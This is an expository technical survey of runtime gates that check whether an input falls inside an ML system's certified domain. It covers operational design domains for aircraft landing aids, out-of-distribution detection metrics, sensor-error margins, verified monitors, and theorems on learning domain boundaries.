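# Runtime Detection of Whether an Input Lies Inside a System's Certified Domain

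## What a certified domain is and what a gate must decide

A guarantee for an AI system holds only under stated conditions. A proof that a neural network's output stays within bounds covers only the inputs that the proof ranges over, and an aviation authority's approval of a landing aid covers only the approaches and weather that the applicant specified. The set of inputs or operating conditions for which a proof, certificate or approval holds is the system's *certified domain*. Outside this domain the system may still work, but the guarantee no longer applies. A system in use therefore needs a *gate*, a component that either accepts each input as inside the certified domain or rejects it, so that a pilot or a simpler fallback system can take over. Engineers have built gates from range checks, learned detectors of unfamiliar data, monitors on a network's internal activations, and statistical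 tests. These gates differ greatly in what can be proved about them, and much of the difference comes from how the domain was specified.

A camera system can help an aircraft land by finding the runway in each video frame. For such a system, *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) used aeronautical standards to define a landing cone, a set of six ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within 4 degrees of the centreline, with roll, pitch and yaw each within set limits. The runway must have distinctive markings, nothing may hide it, the aircraft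 must be in the cone of exactly one runway, and there must be clear daylight without fog or rain. Such conditions make up an operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions for which engineers designed the system, though each regulator words the definition differently.

When a camera frame arrives, the gate must decide whether the approval covers it. Satellite navigation and inertial sensors can show whether the aircraft is inside the cone, but not whether the daylight condition is met. Dario and colleagues built a gate for a runway-detection experiment that checked only the cone, because their images came without weather or lighting records. It would have accepted images taken in thick fog as long as the aircraft was inside the cone.

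### Four ways to write a domain down

The easiest domain to check is a list of inequalities on the network's inputs. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for take-off, with Mach number between 0 and 0.4 and altitude between −1,300 and 15,000 feet. If Mach number and altitude are the network's inputs, an input belongs to the domain when it satisfies all four inequalities. The gate can check all of them because it reads the same two numbers as the network.

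However, the gate has then checked only a pair of numbers, not the aircraft itself. Kaakai and colleagues keep a separate category for data that fall inside the domain because of an error, such as a wrong unit. If someone enters an altitude of 6,000 metres as 6,000 feet, the input passes the check while the aircraft flies at nearly 20,000 feet. The gate's decision is wrong only if the certificate covers the flight itself rather than just the input vector.

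For camera images, inequalities on the input describe the certifier's intended domain very poorly. A colour frame of 1024 by 1024 pixels is a vector of about 3.1 million numbers, and no known short list of inequalities on them defines "clear daylight".

So the landing aid's domain consists of ranges of physical and environmental conditions instead. An input belongs to it if those conditions were within the permitted ranges when the camera took the frame, which the gate can check only through instruments. Sometimes this is easy. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that simple sensor checks can tell when a physical component has left its safe range. If the instrument's error has a known maximum, the gate can avoid accepting inputs outside the domain by tightening the limit by that amount. With a lateral limit of 4 degrees and a sensor error of at most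 0.3 degrees, it accepts readings up to 3.7 degrees.

Even a domain defined by a handful of ranges can be hard to check, as Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) found when they redrew the landing domain for *LARD 2.0*, a set of about 110,000 computer-rendered runway images. Their limits depend on one another; for example, the permitted roll shrinks from 30 degrees to 10 as the aircraft gets closer. A rotation about one axis also changes the angle measured about another. The same runway has slightly different coordinates in different simulators, so a position near the edge of the cone can be inside it in one simulator and outside it in another. To allow for these problems, they added tolerance margins that widen the domain. This is reasonable for labelling a dataset, but a gate that must never accept an input from outside the domain has to move the boundary inward.

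Their cone also differs from the older one, so a descent at 4.5 degrees is outside the limits of Cappi and colleagues but within the newer ones. People decide where the edge of such a domain lies, and they can leave something out. Kaakai and colleagues use the word "novelty" for data that satisfy every parameter on the list but would have been outside the domain had the list contained one more. A landing domain with no entry for weather contains a great deal of novelty, and checking inputs against the list will not detect any of it, however careful the check.

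Proofs about image networks often cover something much smaller than an ODD. A robustness certificate shows that the network's answer stays the same for every input within some distance rᵢ of one tested image xᵢ. The certified domain is then a union of small balls around the tested images, and x belongs to it if ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ rᵢ for at least one i. A gate can check this exactly by computing distances to the stored images. But random sensor noise of one grey level per value moves a frame of 3.1 million values by about 1,800 grey levels in straight-line distance, and the next frame from a moving aircraft lies much further away. Unless the radii are that large, the gate will correctly reject almost every frame of a real flight.

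The remaining kind of domain, and the one most machine-learning research has in mind, is "data like the training data". It has no written definition, and people know it only through samples. Strictly, an input belongs if it came from the same probability distribution as the training set. That depends on the process that produced the input, but the gate receives only the input. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector tries to work around this by computing a learned score and comparing it with a threshold to flag inputs that look unlike the training data.

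Despite the large literature, researchers have not fully agreed on what the detector should detect. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark for such detectors, found that existing work, including founding and theoretical papers, lacked a definition of out-of-distribution data. They defined one distribution as out-of-distribution relative to another if nearly all of its probability falls where the other has almost none. Because this definition compares whole distributions, it cannot be used to classify a single input in a region that both reach. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that only the training examples are unambiguously inside the distribution. They brightened photographs step by step, and at one of the early steps a classifier's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, though it still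 got more than 80% of the pictures right. It is unclear at which step the pictures left the distribution. A definite set, such as all x whose probability density p(x) exceeds some c, could replace the vague one, but p is unknown, so the gate would have to estimate it.

### Design domain, training distribution, model scope

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, reviewed OOD techniques across an autonomous system's life, from specification to operation. They start from the premise that safety claims are conditional on the ODD, and rely on OOD detection to identify when the system leaves it. This is risky because a detector fitted to training data measures whether an input resembles that data, which may not match the ODD.

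Their running example shows that these questions can have different answers. A car maker develops a traffic-sign reader for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training set contains so few pictures of that sign that the network may not learn it. The network also fails to learn some other signs in the training data because of how the developers trained it.

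The third case concerns the *model scope*, the set of inputs on which this particular network gives an acceptable answer. Guérin and colleagues define it as {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f is the network and Ω gives the true answer. Retraining the network changes the scope but not the ODD. A system cannot compute the scope at runtime because that would require the true answer, which the network is there to estimate.

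With three sets there are six ways for an input to be in some and not in others. The sign reader can supply an example of each:

| ODD | Training distribution | Model scope | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside | inside | outside | a common European sign that the network never learned to read |
| inside | outside | outside | a rare European sign, nearly absent from the training data, that the network misreads |
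| inside | outside | inside | another rare sign that the network reads correctly because it resembles a common one |
| outside | inside | inside | a sign from a batch of Chinese street photographs that slipped into the training set, and that the network reads correctly |
| outside | inside | outside | a sign from the same batch that the network misreads |
| outside | outside | inside | a Chinese stop sign, red and octagonal like the European one, with no Chinese pictures in training |

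The rows where the training data spill out of the ODD describe something that happens in practice. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 synthetic training images of LARD, the dataset that preceded *LARD 2.0*, against the landing cone and found only 7,868 (64%) inside it. They discarded the rest before training. An OOD detector fitted to the full set would have learned to accept approaches outside the ODD. A system can also give correct answers beyond the boundary. Bougacha and colleagues trained a runway detector with only in-domain runways as targets, and it still found 4,632 of 8,178 runways that lay just outside the limits.

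Dario and colleagues depict the training distribution and the model scope as lying inside the ODD, and they state that this is a choice. They place the training distribution there because developers ought to collect training data from within the ODD. They set aside any part of the model scope outside the ODD because such inputs should never reach the network.

A gate's designers must decide which set of inputs it should guard. Guérin and colleagues want researchers to judge runtime monitors on the model scope alone, because wrong answers cause the harm and OOD detection is only a proxy for finding them. Ryan and McDermid take a similar view. They worry that defining a domain in human terms, such as road types and weather, creates false confidence, because the network's effective domain is made up of arrays of numbers. Fog that makes driving harder for a person may not affect the network,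 and an object detector labeled street art on a building as a bus, though no driver would mistake it for traffic. They propose probing the network to find its real domain, but admit that they do not know how feasible this is.

This is persuasive as advice about the safety of the whole system, but a gate has to decide a different question, which is whether the input lies inside the certified domain. A European approval does not extend to China even if the network reads a Chinese stop sign correctly, so a gate that lets the sign through has failed. Conversely, an approval may tolerate a certain rate of missed runways within the domain. If a gate accepts a clear-daylight frame and the network then misses the runway, the gate has still worked correctly, and catching the miss is the job of another component. Hodge and colleagues make a related complaint that some authors treat "in distribution"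 as safe and "out of distribution" as unsafe, and read a detector's accuracy as a level of safety. An unfamiliar input can be harmless, and a component that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the other 1%.

### Two errors, and a name with two meanings

Let C be the certified domain and A the set of inputs that the gate accepts. A *false acceptance* is an input in A but not in C. A *false rejection* is an input in C but not in A. The gate is *sound* if A lies entirely within C under the gate's stated assumptions, such as that a sensor's error never exceeds its specified limit. A gate that rejects everything is also sound, so a claim of soundness is of little use without the share of inputs in C that the gate accepts.

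Research papers rarely use these words and refer instead to false positives, a term whose meaning depends on which side the writer counts as positive. The main metric for an OOD detector is usually FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) explains it in a way that suits a gate, as the fraction of outside inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of inside inputs pass. In this sense FPR95 is a false-acceptance rate. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses it the same way.

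But the influential early paper *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counted outsiders as positive. Its FPR95 is a false-rejection rate, the chance that an insider raises a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outsiders. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, still follows that convention. The original *OpenOOD* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) counted insiders as positive, but Zhang and colleagues state that version 1.5 counts outsiders as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) found that several well-known papers cite one another but swap the two definitions without saying so, and it proposed subscripts to distinguish them. In the statistical literature on conformal novelty tests, the null hypothesis is that the input is an insider,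 so a false positive again means a rejected insider.

The two numbers can be far apart for the same detector, though a table could list either as FPR95. Suppose insiders' strangeness scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outsiders' scores follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A threshold that accepts 95% of insiders also accepts about 25% of outsiders, while one that catches 95% of outsiders rejects about 61% of insiders.

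The difference between the two quantities matters when writing requirements. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to specify a false-positive rate of X% at a true-positive rate of Y%, rather than vaguely asking for a robust detector. The advice is sound but incomplete, because a supplier could meet a requirement worded this way with either quantity, and only one of them limits how many out-of-domain inputs are accepted.

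### How many accepted inputs lie outside

Even with the right definition, a false-acceptance rate does not tell an operator how many of the accepted inputs are outsiders. That depends on how common outsiders are. Let π be the share of outsiders among all arriving inputs, f the false-acceptance rate and t the share of insiders that the gate accepts. Of all inputs, a fraction πf are outsiders that get in and a fraction (1 − π)t are insiders that get in, so the share of accepted inputs that lie outside is

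πf / (πf + (1 − π)t).

A detector with an FPR95 of 50% has f = 50% and t = 95%. If one input in a hundred is an outsider, the share of accepted inputs that are outsiders is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.9405), or about 0.5%. If one in ten is an outsider, the share is about 5.5%. The same gate, with the same threshold, can therefore look excellent on a route with few outsiders and poor on a route with more.

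The small figure also makes the gate look better than it is. Out of a million inputs at π = 1%, 10,000 are outsiders and the gate lets in 5,000 of them. The percentage is low almost entirely because insiders are so much more common. The gate also rejects 49,500 insiders along with the other 5,000 outsiders, so about nine in ten rejections are mistaken. People who have to respond to those alarms may well look for ways to switch the gate off.

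Benchmarks fix π for convenience. *ProtoGCD* (2025) tests with equal numbers of insiders and outsiders, and Hendrycks and colleagues used one outsider for every five insiders. At those ratios, outsiders would make up about 34% and 9.5% of the inputs that the gate above accepts. Zhang and colleagues define the formal aim of OOD detection as minimising open space risk, which is the formula above with π set to one half. None of these values of π comes from a log of real operations, and none should be used in place of a value that does.

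In practice, π also varies between flights, because conditions such as fog affect many consecutive frames. A fleet may average 1% out-of-domain frames over a year because most flights have none and a few consist entirely of them. On those few flights, every frame the gate accepts is a false acceptance.

An adversary who controls what the camera sees can make every input fall outside the domain. Then π = 1, and the formula gives 100% for any f above zero. The adversary can also choose which outside inputs to present, so f no longer predicts how often the gate will wrongly accept an input, because f is an average over the outside examples the testers collected. If the gate accepts 0.1% of those examples, an attacker with a copy of it can try similar inputs offline, find one that passes after about a thousand attempts on average, and then present that input every time.

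## Proofs for domains written down as explicit sets

When the certified domain is a list of inequalities on the vector that the network receives, the gate can decide membership exactly by checking them. It never rejects an input inside the domain or accepts one outside it, so an attacker cannot find an outside input that the gate accepts. Membership is harder to decide when the domain describes something other than that vector, such as an altitude or the weather in a photograph.

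### Checking the network's own input

Researchers who prove properties of neural networks routinely write domains in this form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest. Each problem consists of a network, a time limit, a condition on the input and a condition on the output. The input condition can contain several lists of constraints, and an input meets the condition if it satisfies every constraint in at least one list. If every list gives a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the vector, the domain is a union of boxes. Linear inequalities that combine several entries give polytopes instead. A verification tool has to account for every point of such a set at once, which can take minutes or hours. The gate only has to check one vector against the inequalities, which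 takes ten comparisons for a box with five inputs.

Even with an explicit set, a gate must handle the boundary carefully. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance on the constraints when the organisers checked a claimed counterexample. For 2026 they removed it from the input constraints because it enlarges the domain. One tool could prove a property on the original set while another found a failure just outside it, and both answers would count as correct. A gate that checks x ≤ 1 with a tolerance of one millionth also accepts inputs that the proof never covered. The gate must also parse the domain file the same way the verifier did. The contest's old file format had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. The version released in 2026 has a formal grammar.

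A gate that tests membership exactly does not fix weaknesses in the proof. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks round their calculations. Ladner and colleagues concede that verdicts extremely close to a property's boundary can depend on numerical details of how the network runs.

In one design for aircraft collision avoidance, the explicit domain is the finite set of encounters in a reference table, which lists the right advisory for each. The full table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, far more than current avionics offer. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compressed two simplified, open-source versions of the table into neural networks. They then ran the networks on every entry and stored each input that a network got wrong in a small lookup table. The system checks the lookup table first and uses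 the network only if the input is not there, so it gives the reference advisory for every input in the simplified table. The horizontal version has 40 networks with 53,792 input points each. The networks reproduced 99.65% of the entries on average, and the whole system, including the lookup table, takes up 4.76 MiB.

When the certified domain is a finite set of grid points, a real encounter almost never falls exactly on one, so the system rounds each encounter to the nearest point. Checking membership after rounding would be useless, because every rounded encounter is in the set. For example, an intruder 80,000 feet away would round to the edge of the grid at 56,000 feet and pass. The gate has to check that the encounter is within the grid's ranges before rounding it.

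The proof does not cover the rounding, so it does not show that the advisory at the grid point suits the actual encounter. If the grid's 41 bearings are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours are 9 degrees apart and rounding can shift a bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. An earlier design from 2021 covered the values between grid points by proving agreement over 304,000 whole boxes, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues leave coverage between grid points to future work.

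The horizontal networks also show why checking a network's input may not be enough. Each network takes the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading as input. The underlying table assumes that both aircraft fly at exactly 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, while the aviation standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. An intruder at 400 knots can produce the same three inputs as one at 118, so the gate has to get the speed from another source. Christensen and colleagues present these systems as proofs of concept, and a production version would need to include speed as a dimension of the table.

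### Conditions that have to be measured

The gate gets speed and altitude from instruments, so it must tighten its limits to allow for their errors. Let y be the true state and ŷ the reading, and suppose that the error ‖ŷ − y‖ is at most e. Any state within e of ŷ could then be the true one, so the gate should accept ŷ only if *all* of those states lie in C.

This rule is sound because the true state is one of the states it checks. It is also the most permissive sound rule for a gate that uses one reading. If a gate accepts some ŷ although a state z within e of ŷ lies outside C, the aircraft could be at z while the instrument shows ŷ, and the gate would falsely accept.

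Suppose a drone's certificate covers altitudes from 20 to 50 metres and its altimeter is accurate to within 3 metres. The gate accepts readings from 23 to 47 metres. At a true altitude of 25 metres, readings can range from 22 to 28, so the gate sometimes rejects the drone even though it is inside the domain. The gate is certain to accept only when every possible reading falls between 23 and 47, which requires a true altitude from 26 to 44 metres, or 18 of the 30 certified metres. In general, a maximum error of e narrows the range of accepted readings by e at each end and the range of altitudes that always pass by 2e at each end. With an error of 7.5 metres, only an altitude of exactly 35 metres always passes, and with an error above 15 metres, the gate rejects everything.

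The loss grows quickly with the number of conditions. If a domain consists of six independent ranges and 60% of each always passes, the region that always passes is 0.6⁶ of the volume, or about 5%. The landing cone allows descent paths of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. With an error of 0.3 degrees, only paths from 2.8 to 3.2 degrees, a quarter of that range, are certain to be accepted.

Some limits depend on several measured quantities. Suppose the limit is a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ ≤ b, and the i-th instrument is wrong by at most eᵢ. The true left-hand side then exceeds the measured one by at most |a₁|e₁ + … + |aₙ|eₙ, so the gate subtracts this sum from b. For example, if the maximum permitted roll is 10 + 8d degrees at d nautical miles, and the errors are at most 1 degree in roll and 0.1 nautical miles in distance, the gate lowers the limit by 1 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.8 degrees. For a polytope, the gate must correct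 each inequality this way.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, use the same rule in a formal logic for controlled machines and call it contraction. They assume that sensor error never exceeds a known bound, and leave outliers to an earlier processing step. The gate's soundness depends on this assumption. A data sheet that lists an error of at most 3 metres for 95% of readings does not supply such a bound, and without one a gate can at best give a probability that the proof's assumptions hold. The rule also does not protect against a broken instrument. If the altimeter always reads 5 metres too high, it shows 24 metres when the drone is at 19, and the gate accepts the reading.

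Past readings can expose some of these faults. Suppose an intruder's speed is constant and the sensor's error is at most 0.1. A reading of 0.42 puts the speed between 0.32 and 0.52, and a second reading of 0.58 puts it between 0.48 and 0.68. The speed must then be between 0.48 and 0.52, so the gate can use a much smaller margin. If two such ranges don't overlap, either the sensor's error has exceeded 0.1 or the speed has changed.

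This works much better when the monitor keeps the whole history. Mitsch and Platzer show that a monitor that compares only consecutive readings can miss a slow drift, because each step looks plausible by itself. The permitted discrepancy after n steps is 2e(n + 1), which in this example reaches 2.2 after ten steps, more than four times the intruder's speed of 0.5 in their simulation. Even the whole history can't reveal a constant offset, because the readings remain consistent with each other.

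### Monitors that are themselves proved correct

A safety proof for a controlled machine also makes assumptions about how one state leads to the next. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that the proof is about a mathematical model and applies to the real machine only as far as the model is adequate. The certified domain is then a set of *transitions*, and the gate has to decide whether the model could have produced the transition the sensors just recorded. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method that automatically generates such a gate, along with a proof that the gate is correct.

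Their running example is a water tank with maximum level m. A controller chooses the inflow f at least once every ε seconds, and the proof shows that the tank never overflows if f is never more than (m − x)/ε, where x is the current level. Writing a plus sign for values in the newer of two consecutive samples, and t⁺ for the time between them, the generated check is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

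Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and now contains 95, and the controller acts at least every 10 seconds. The controller may then choose an inflow of up to 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.5 and the tank contains 97 litres after 10 seconds instead of the 100 expected under the model, there is no overflow, but the check fails. The tank may have a leak, which the model does not include, so the proof no longer applies. In practice, the equation needs some slack for ordinary disturbances, which the modeller can include in the model before proving it safe.

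To derive the checks, a theorem prover attempts to prove that the model allows a transition from any earlier sample to any later one. This is false in general, so the attempt leaves arithmetic conditions that the prover cannot establish in advance, and these become the runtime check. By the correctness theorem, the current state is safe if the first sample satisfies the original proof's starting condition and every consecutive pair of samples passes the check. The argument is by induction. Each passing pair is a step the model allows, so a chain of them is a run of the model, and the original proof covers all runs.

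Checking the safety condition directly would detect an overflow too late to prevent it, although the check would be simpler. The generated check also needs little computation, because the amount grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. To guard against rounding errors, Mitsch and Platzer represent each number as an interval that contains the true value. The gate accepts x ≤ m only if the upper end of the interval for x is no higher than the lower end of the interval for m, which is the shrunken-set rule applied to arithmetic. The gate does not observe the system between samples, and any guarantee about those periods requires a limit on how far the real machine can depart from the model.

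Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, extended this chain of proofs to machine code and ran the result on a small robot that must not hit obstacles. Each comparison in their program returns true, false or unknown, and the gate treats unknown as a failure. This is about as close as a gate has come to being certified itself. The paper lists what a user still has to trust, including the core code of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines), a parser, the arithmetic solvers, and the separation of the gate's memory from that of the untrusted controller.

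The theorem for the compiled program also assumes the function that reads the sensors returns true values, although Bohrer and colleagues note that intervals could in principle represent sensor error. The program's response to a failed check depends on what failed. If the untrusted controller chose a forbidden speed, a proved fallback replaces the command before it reaches the motors. If the environment broke the model's assumptions, the program leaves its control loop and hands over to unverified recovery code, because the fallback's proof relied on those assumptions.

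A monitor is sound if every invalid input raises an alarm. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) starts from a contract A ⇒ G, meaning that a component guarantees G as long as its environment satisfies A, and adds a monitor that should raise an alarm when A fails. The paper proves that valid inputs never raise an alarm, which rules out false rejections but does not establish soundness.

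In an example from Sokolsky and colleagues, a program computes the distance travelled from a file of GPS points, one per line, and a monitor checks the values after a standard input library has read them. In one version of the program, if the data source stops sending line breaks, the library treats all the points as a single line and the program uses only the first point. Every value is within its permitted range, so the monitor raises no alarm, even though the distance is wrong. They suggest stronger checks, such as a field that gives the number of points, or a monitor inside the library.

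### Image sets that stand in for the camera

These methods need a domain that someone can write down, which is difficult when the inputs are photographs. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, avoided this problem for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a wing-mounted camera. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce the camera's picture from the aircraft's position and heading and two further numbers that stand for variations such as the visibility of the centreline. Joining the two networks gives one network with four inputs instead of the image's 128 pixels. They divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the possible steering commands for each. They then proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions, and that from moderate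 starting headings it settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

The proof covers every image the generator can produce. If G is the generator, s the aircraft's state and z the two further numbers, the certified images for that state are {G(z, s) : z ∈ Z}. After the first results, Katz and colleagues narrowed Z from ±1 to ±0.8 for each number, because the generator often produced visibly flawed images near the ends of the original range.

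A gate for this domain would have to decide whether some z produces the incoming photograph. Almost no photograph would pass, because images generated from four numbers fill almost none of the space of 128-pixel images. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the generator is unlikely to reproduce even its own training images exactly, so they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. These distances are useful for comparing generators, but the steering proof does not cover images that are only close to a generated one. The training images also came from a flight simulator, so the distances do not measure how far a photograph of a real runway would be from the set.

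A stronger proof, covering all images within some distance r of a generated one, could make the domain checkable. The gate could use any search method and accept a photograph once it found one generated image within r. A failed search would lead only to a false rejection. Katz and colleagues mention adding noise to the generated images as future work. Even with such a proof, the gate would need independent information about the aircraft's state. If a misplaced line makes the runway's edge look like its centre, the photograph may perfectly match an image generated for a different position.

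Later work has mostly improved the proofs. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced the overestimation that builds up when a tool analyses many control steps. They also proved sets of states safe for an emergency braking system whose generated images have 24 times as many values, where the earlier method could not prove any state safe. They state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. Engineers who want a gate for a taxiing network have to use learned guards, which are supported by evidence from simulation and flight tests.

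Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, describe bad weather without a generator. In the driving simulator CARLA they rendered pairs of pictures from the same camera position, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. The certified images are all the blends between the two,

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_cond − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

They then bounded how far these blends could push the steering away from its value on the clear picture. A network passes if the deviation, averaged over all the tested positions on a route, stays below the amount that would take the car out of its lane, even if s varies from one position to the next. They tested two networks on each of two roads, one trained only on clear pictures and one trained on all four conditions:

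| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | certified | not certified | not certified |
| Highway, all four conditions | certified | certified | certified |
| Arterial road, clear only | not certified | not certified | not certified |
| Arterial road, all four conditions | not certified | not certified | certified |

A check at full fog alone would have passed the clear-trained network on the arterial road, because the deviation there was only 69% of the permitted amount. At a 41% blend, the deviation slightly exceeded the limit, and in simulated driving the car left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues left out rain because CARLA renders it with a random element that two pictures cannot represent.

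They propose the method as a complement to simulation testing and give no way to check membership on the road. For a given camera position, a simple gate could set d = x_cond − x_clear, compute s = (x − x_clear)·d / ‖d‖², and accept x if s lies between 0 and 1 and the blend for that s reproduces x exactly. But this requires a stored pair of pictures from exactly the same position, and the verified positions are about 14 metres apart. A passing car or a small sideways shift would also make the match fail, so the gate would reject practically every frame on a real road.

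A fog sensor seems a more practical gate, but a reading of light fog does not show that the camera's picture is one of the certified blends. A half-and-half blend of a clear and a foggy picture may not affect the network as fog of half the density would. Ghalan and colleagues ran into this problem with a standard formula for fog. The formula's pictures matched CARLA's fog fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to them than to CARLA's, so they abandoned the formula.

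### Verifying each image as it arrives

A system could run a verifier on every input instead of describing the domain in advance. The gate would try to compute a robustness certificate of fixed radius ε around each camera frame x, and accept the frame if the proof succeeds.

An attacker who can change an image by at most ε cannot both alter the network's answer and get past the gate. Suppose the attacker changes an image x into x′, and the verifier proves that the answer is constant within ε of x′. The original image lies in that region, so the network gives both images the same answer.

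However, the proof shows only that the answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. A network that labels every image "stop sign" passes at every input and for every ε. A traffic-sign reader certified for Europe may likewise give a wrong but very stable reading of a Chinese sign. To establish correctness, the gate needs a labelled image within ε of x that the network classifies correctly, and some reason to believe that the true answer is the same for both images. The domain is then again a union of small balls around known images, and hardly any frame from a moving vehicle will fall inside one.

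Speed is another obstacle, though perhaps a temporary one for small networks. The contest's rules give an example of 100 images with a limit of 3.6 minutes each. A camera that takes 30 frames a second would record 6,480 frames in 3.6 minutes. Ghalan and colleagues needed a few minutes for a route of 133 positions with 16 calculations at each, or roughly a tenth of a second per calculation. But their networks were small, and each calculation covered a short stretch of blends described by one number, whereas a ball around an image lets every pixel vary. If the verifier runs out of time, the gate has to reject the frame, so on a large network the gate could remain sound about stability but accept almost no frames.

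## Theorems on learning a domain's boundary from samples

When a domain is known only through examples of inputs inside it, no algorithm can find its boundary without further assumptions. Some assumptions make this possible, but an operational design domain often violates them. Most of them also concern where inputs outside the domain lie, which examples from inside cannot reveal.

### The learning problem

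Insiders follow a probability distribution D_in and outsiders follow another, D_out. The developers can draw examples from D_in but never see D_out. In use, a share π of the inputs comes from D_out and the rest from D_in. The gate's *risk* is the share of all inputs that it judges wrongly:

risk = (1 − π) × (false-rejection rate) + π × (false-acceptance rate).

Because the developers never see an outsider, they must assume something about the pair (D_in, D_out). The theory expresses this assumption as a set of candidate pairs. The algorithm is given the set but not which candidate is true. To count as a successful learner, it must bring the risk close to the lowest achievable value for every candidate in the set.

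Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish uniform from non-uniform learning. Learning is *uniform* if developers can calculate beforehand how many examples will be enough for every candidate. It is *non-uniform* if the algorithm always eventually stops with an accurate gate, but nobody can predict how many examples it will need. A non-uniform result is still useful, but a project could not use it to budget for data collection.

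### When insiders and outsiders can look the same

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a detector can fail even when its developers know D_in exactly. If different inputs can share a detector's score, some outside distribution produces exactly the same distribution of scores as D_in. The detector rejects inputs from that outside distribution no more often than it rejects inputs from D_in, which is no better than guessing.

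For example, if a detector scores each roll of a die by the probability that a fair die would land on that face, every roll of a fair die scores 1/6. So does every roll of a loaded die that always lands on three, so no threshold on a single roll's score can tell the two dice apart. A different score might detect this loaded die but would miss another. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that comparing detectors makes sense only after someone has specified which outside distributions matter.

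They also proved that some error is unavoidable whenever insiders and outsiders can take the same values. Suppose insiders are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outsiders between 0.8 and 1.8. A fifth of each group lands between 0.8 and 1, where nothing distinguishes them. If π is the share of all inputs that are outsiders, a gate that accepts this stretch has a risk of 0.2π, and one that rejects it has a risk of 0.2(1 − π). Rejecting is better when outsiders make up more than half of all inputs, but examples of insiders contain no information about that share.

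*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves an impossibility theorem from this dependence. An algorithm trained only on insiders outputs the same gate whatever π is, so its risk plotted against π is a straight line. In the example, the lowest achievable risk is 0.2 × min(π, 1 − π), which rises to 10% at π = ½ and then falls, so no straight line can match it. Learning therefore fails for any non-trivial class of gates if the candidates include every possible pair. Knowing π would remove this obstacle, but not the errors in the overlap.

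Many papers report the AUC, the probability that a random insider scores higher than a random outsider. The AUC does not depend on π, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved matching impossibility results for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They advise against expecting any detector to work universally.

Researchers disagree about whether the datasets in common experiments overlap. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, assign higher probability density to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own pictures. Some researchers inferred that house numbers lie in a high-density region of the CIFAR-10 distribution that is so small that samples never come from it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath find this implausible, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10 even after infinitely many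 attempts. They argue that the true density there is zero and that the models' estimates are wrong. If so, the overlap theorems do not apply to these datasets, but a gate that relies on a learned density can still badly misjudge inputs from outside the domain.

### Why separate regions are not enough

The *support* of a distribution is the region in which it can produce inputs. If the supports of the two distributions are disjoint, every input has a definite status and a perfect gate exists, but finding it is difficult.

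Fang and colleagues showed that learning can fail even here. They proved that, for gates built from fully connected neural networks, learning succeeds over all disjoint pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition, since a frame of 3.1 million values with 256 levels each has finitely many versions. But that number is about 7.6 million digits long, and the theorem guarantees success only as the number of examples grows without limit.

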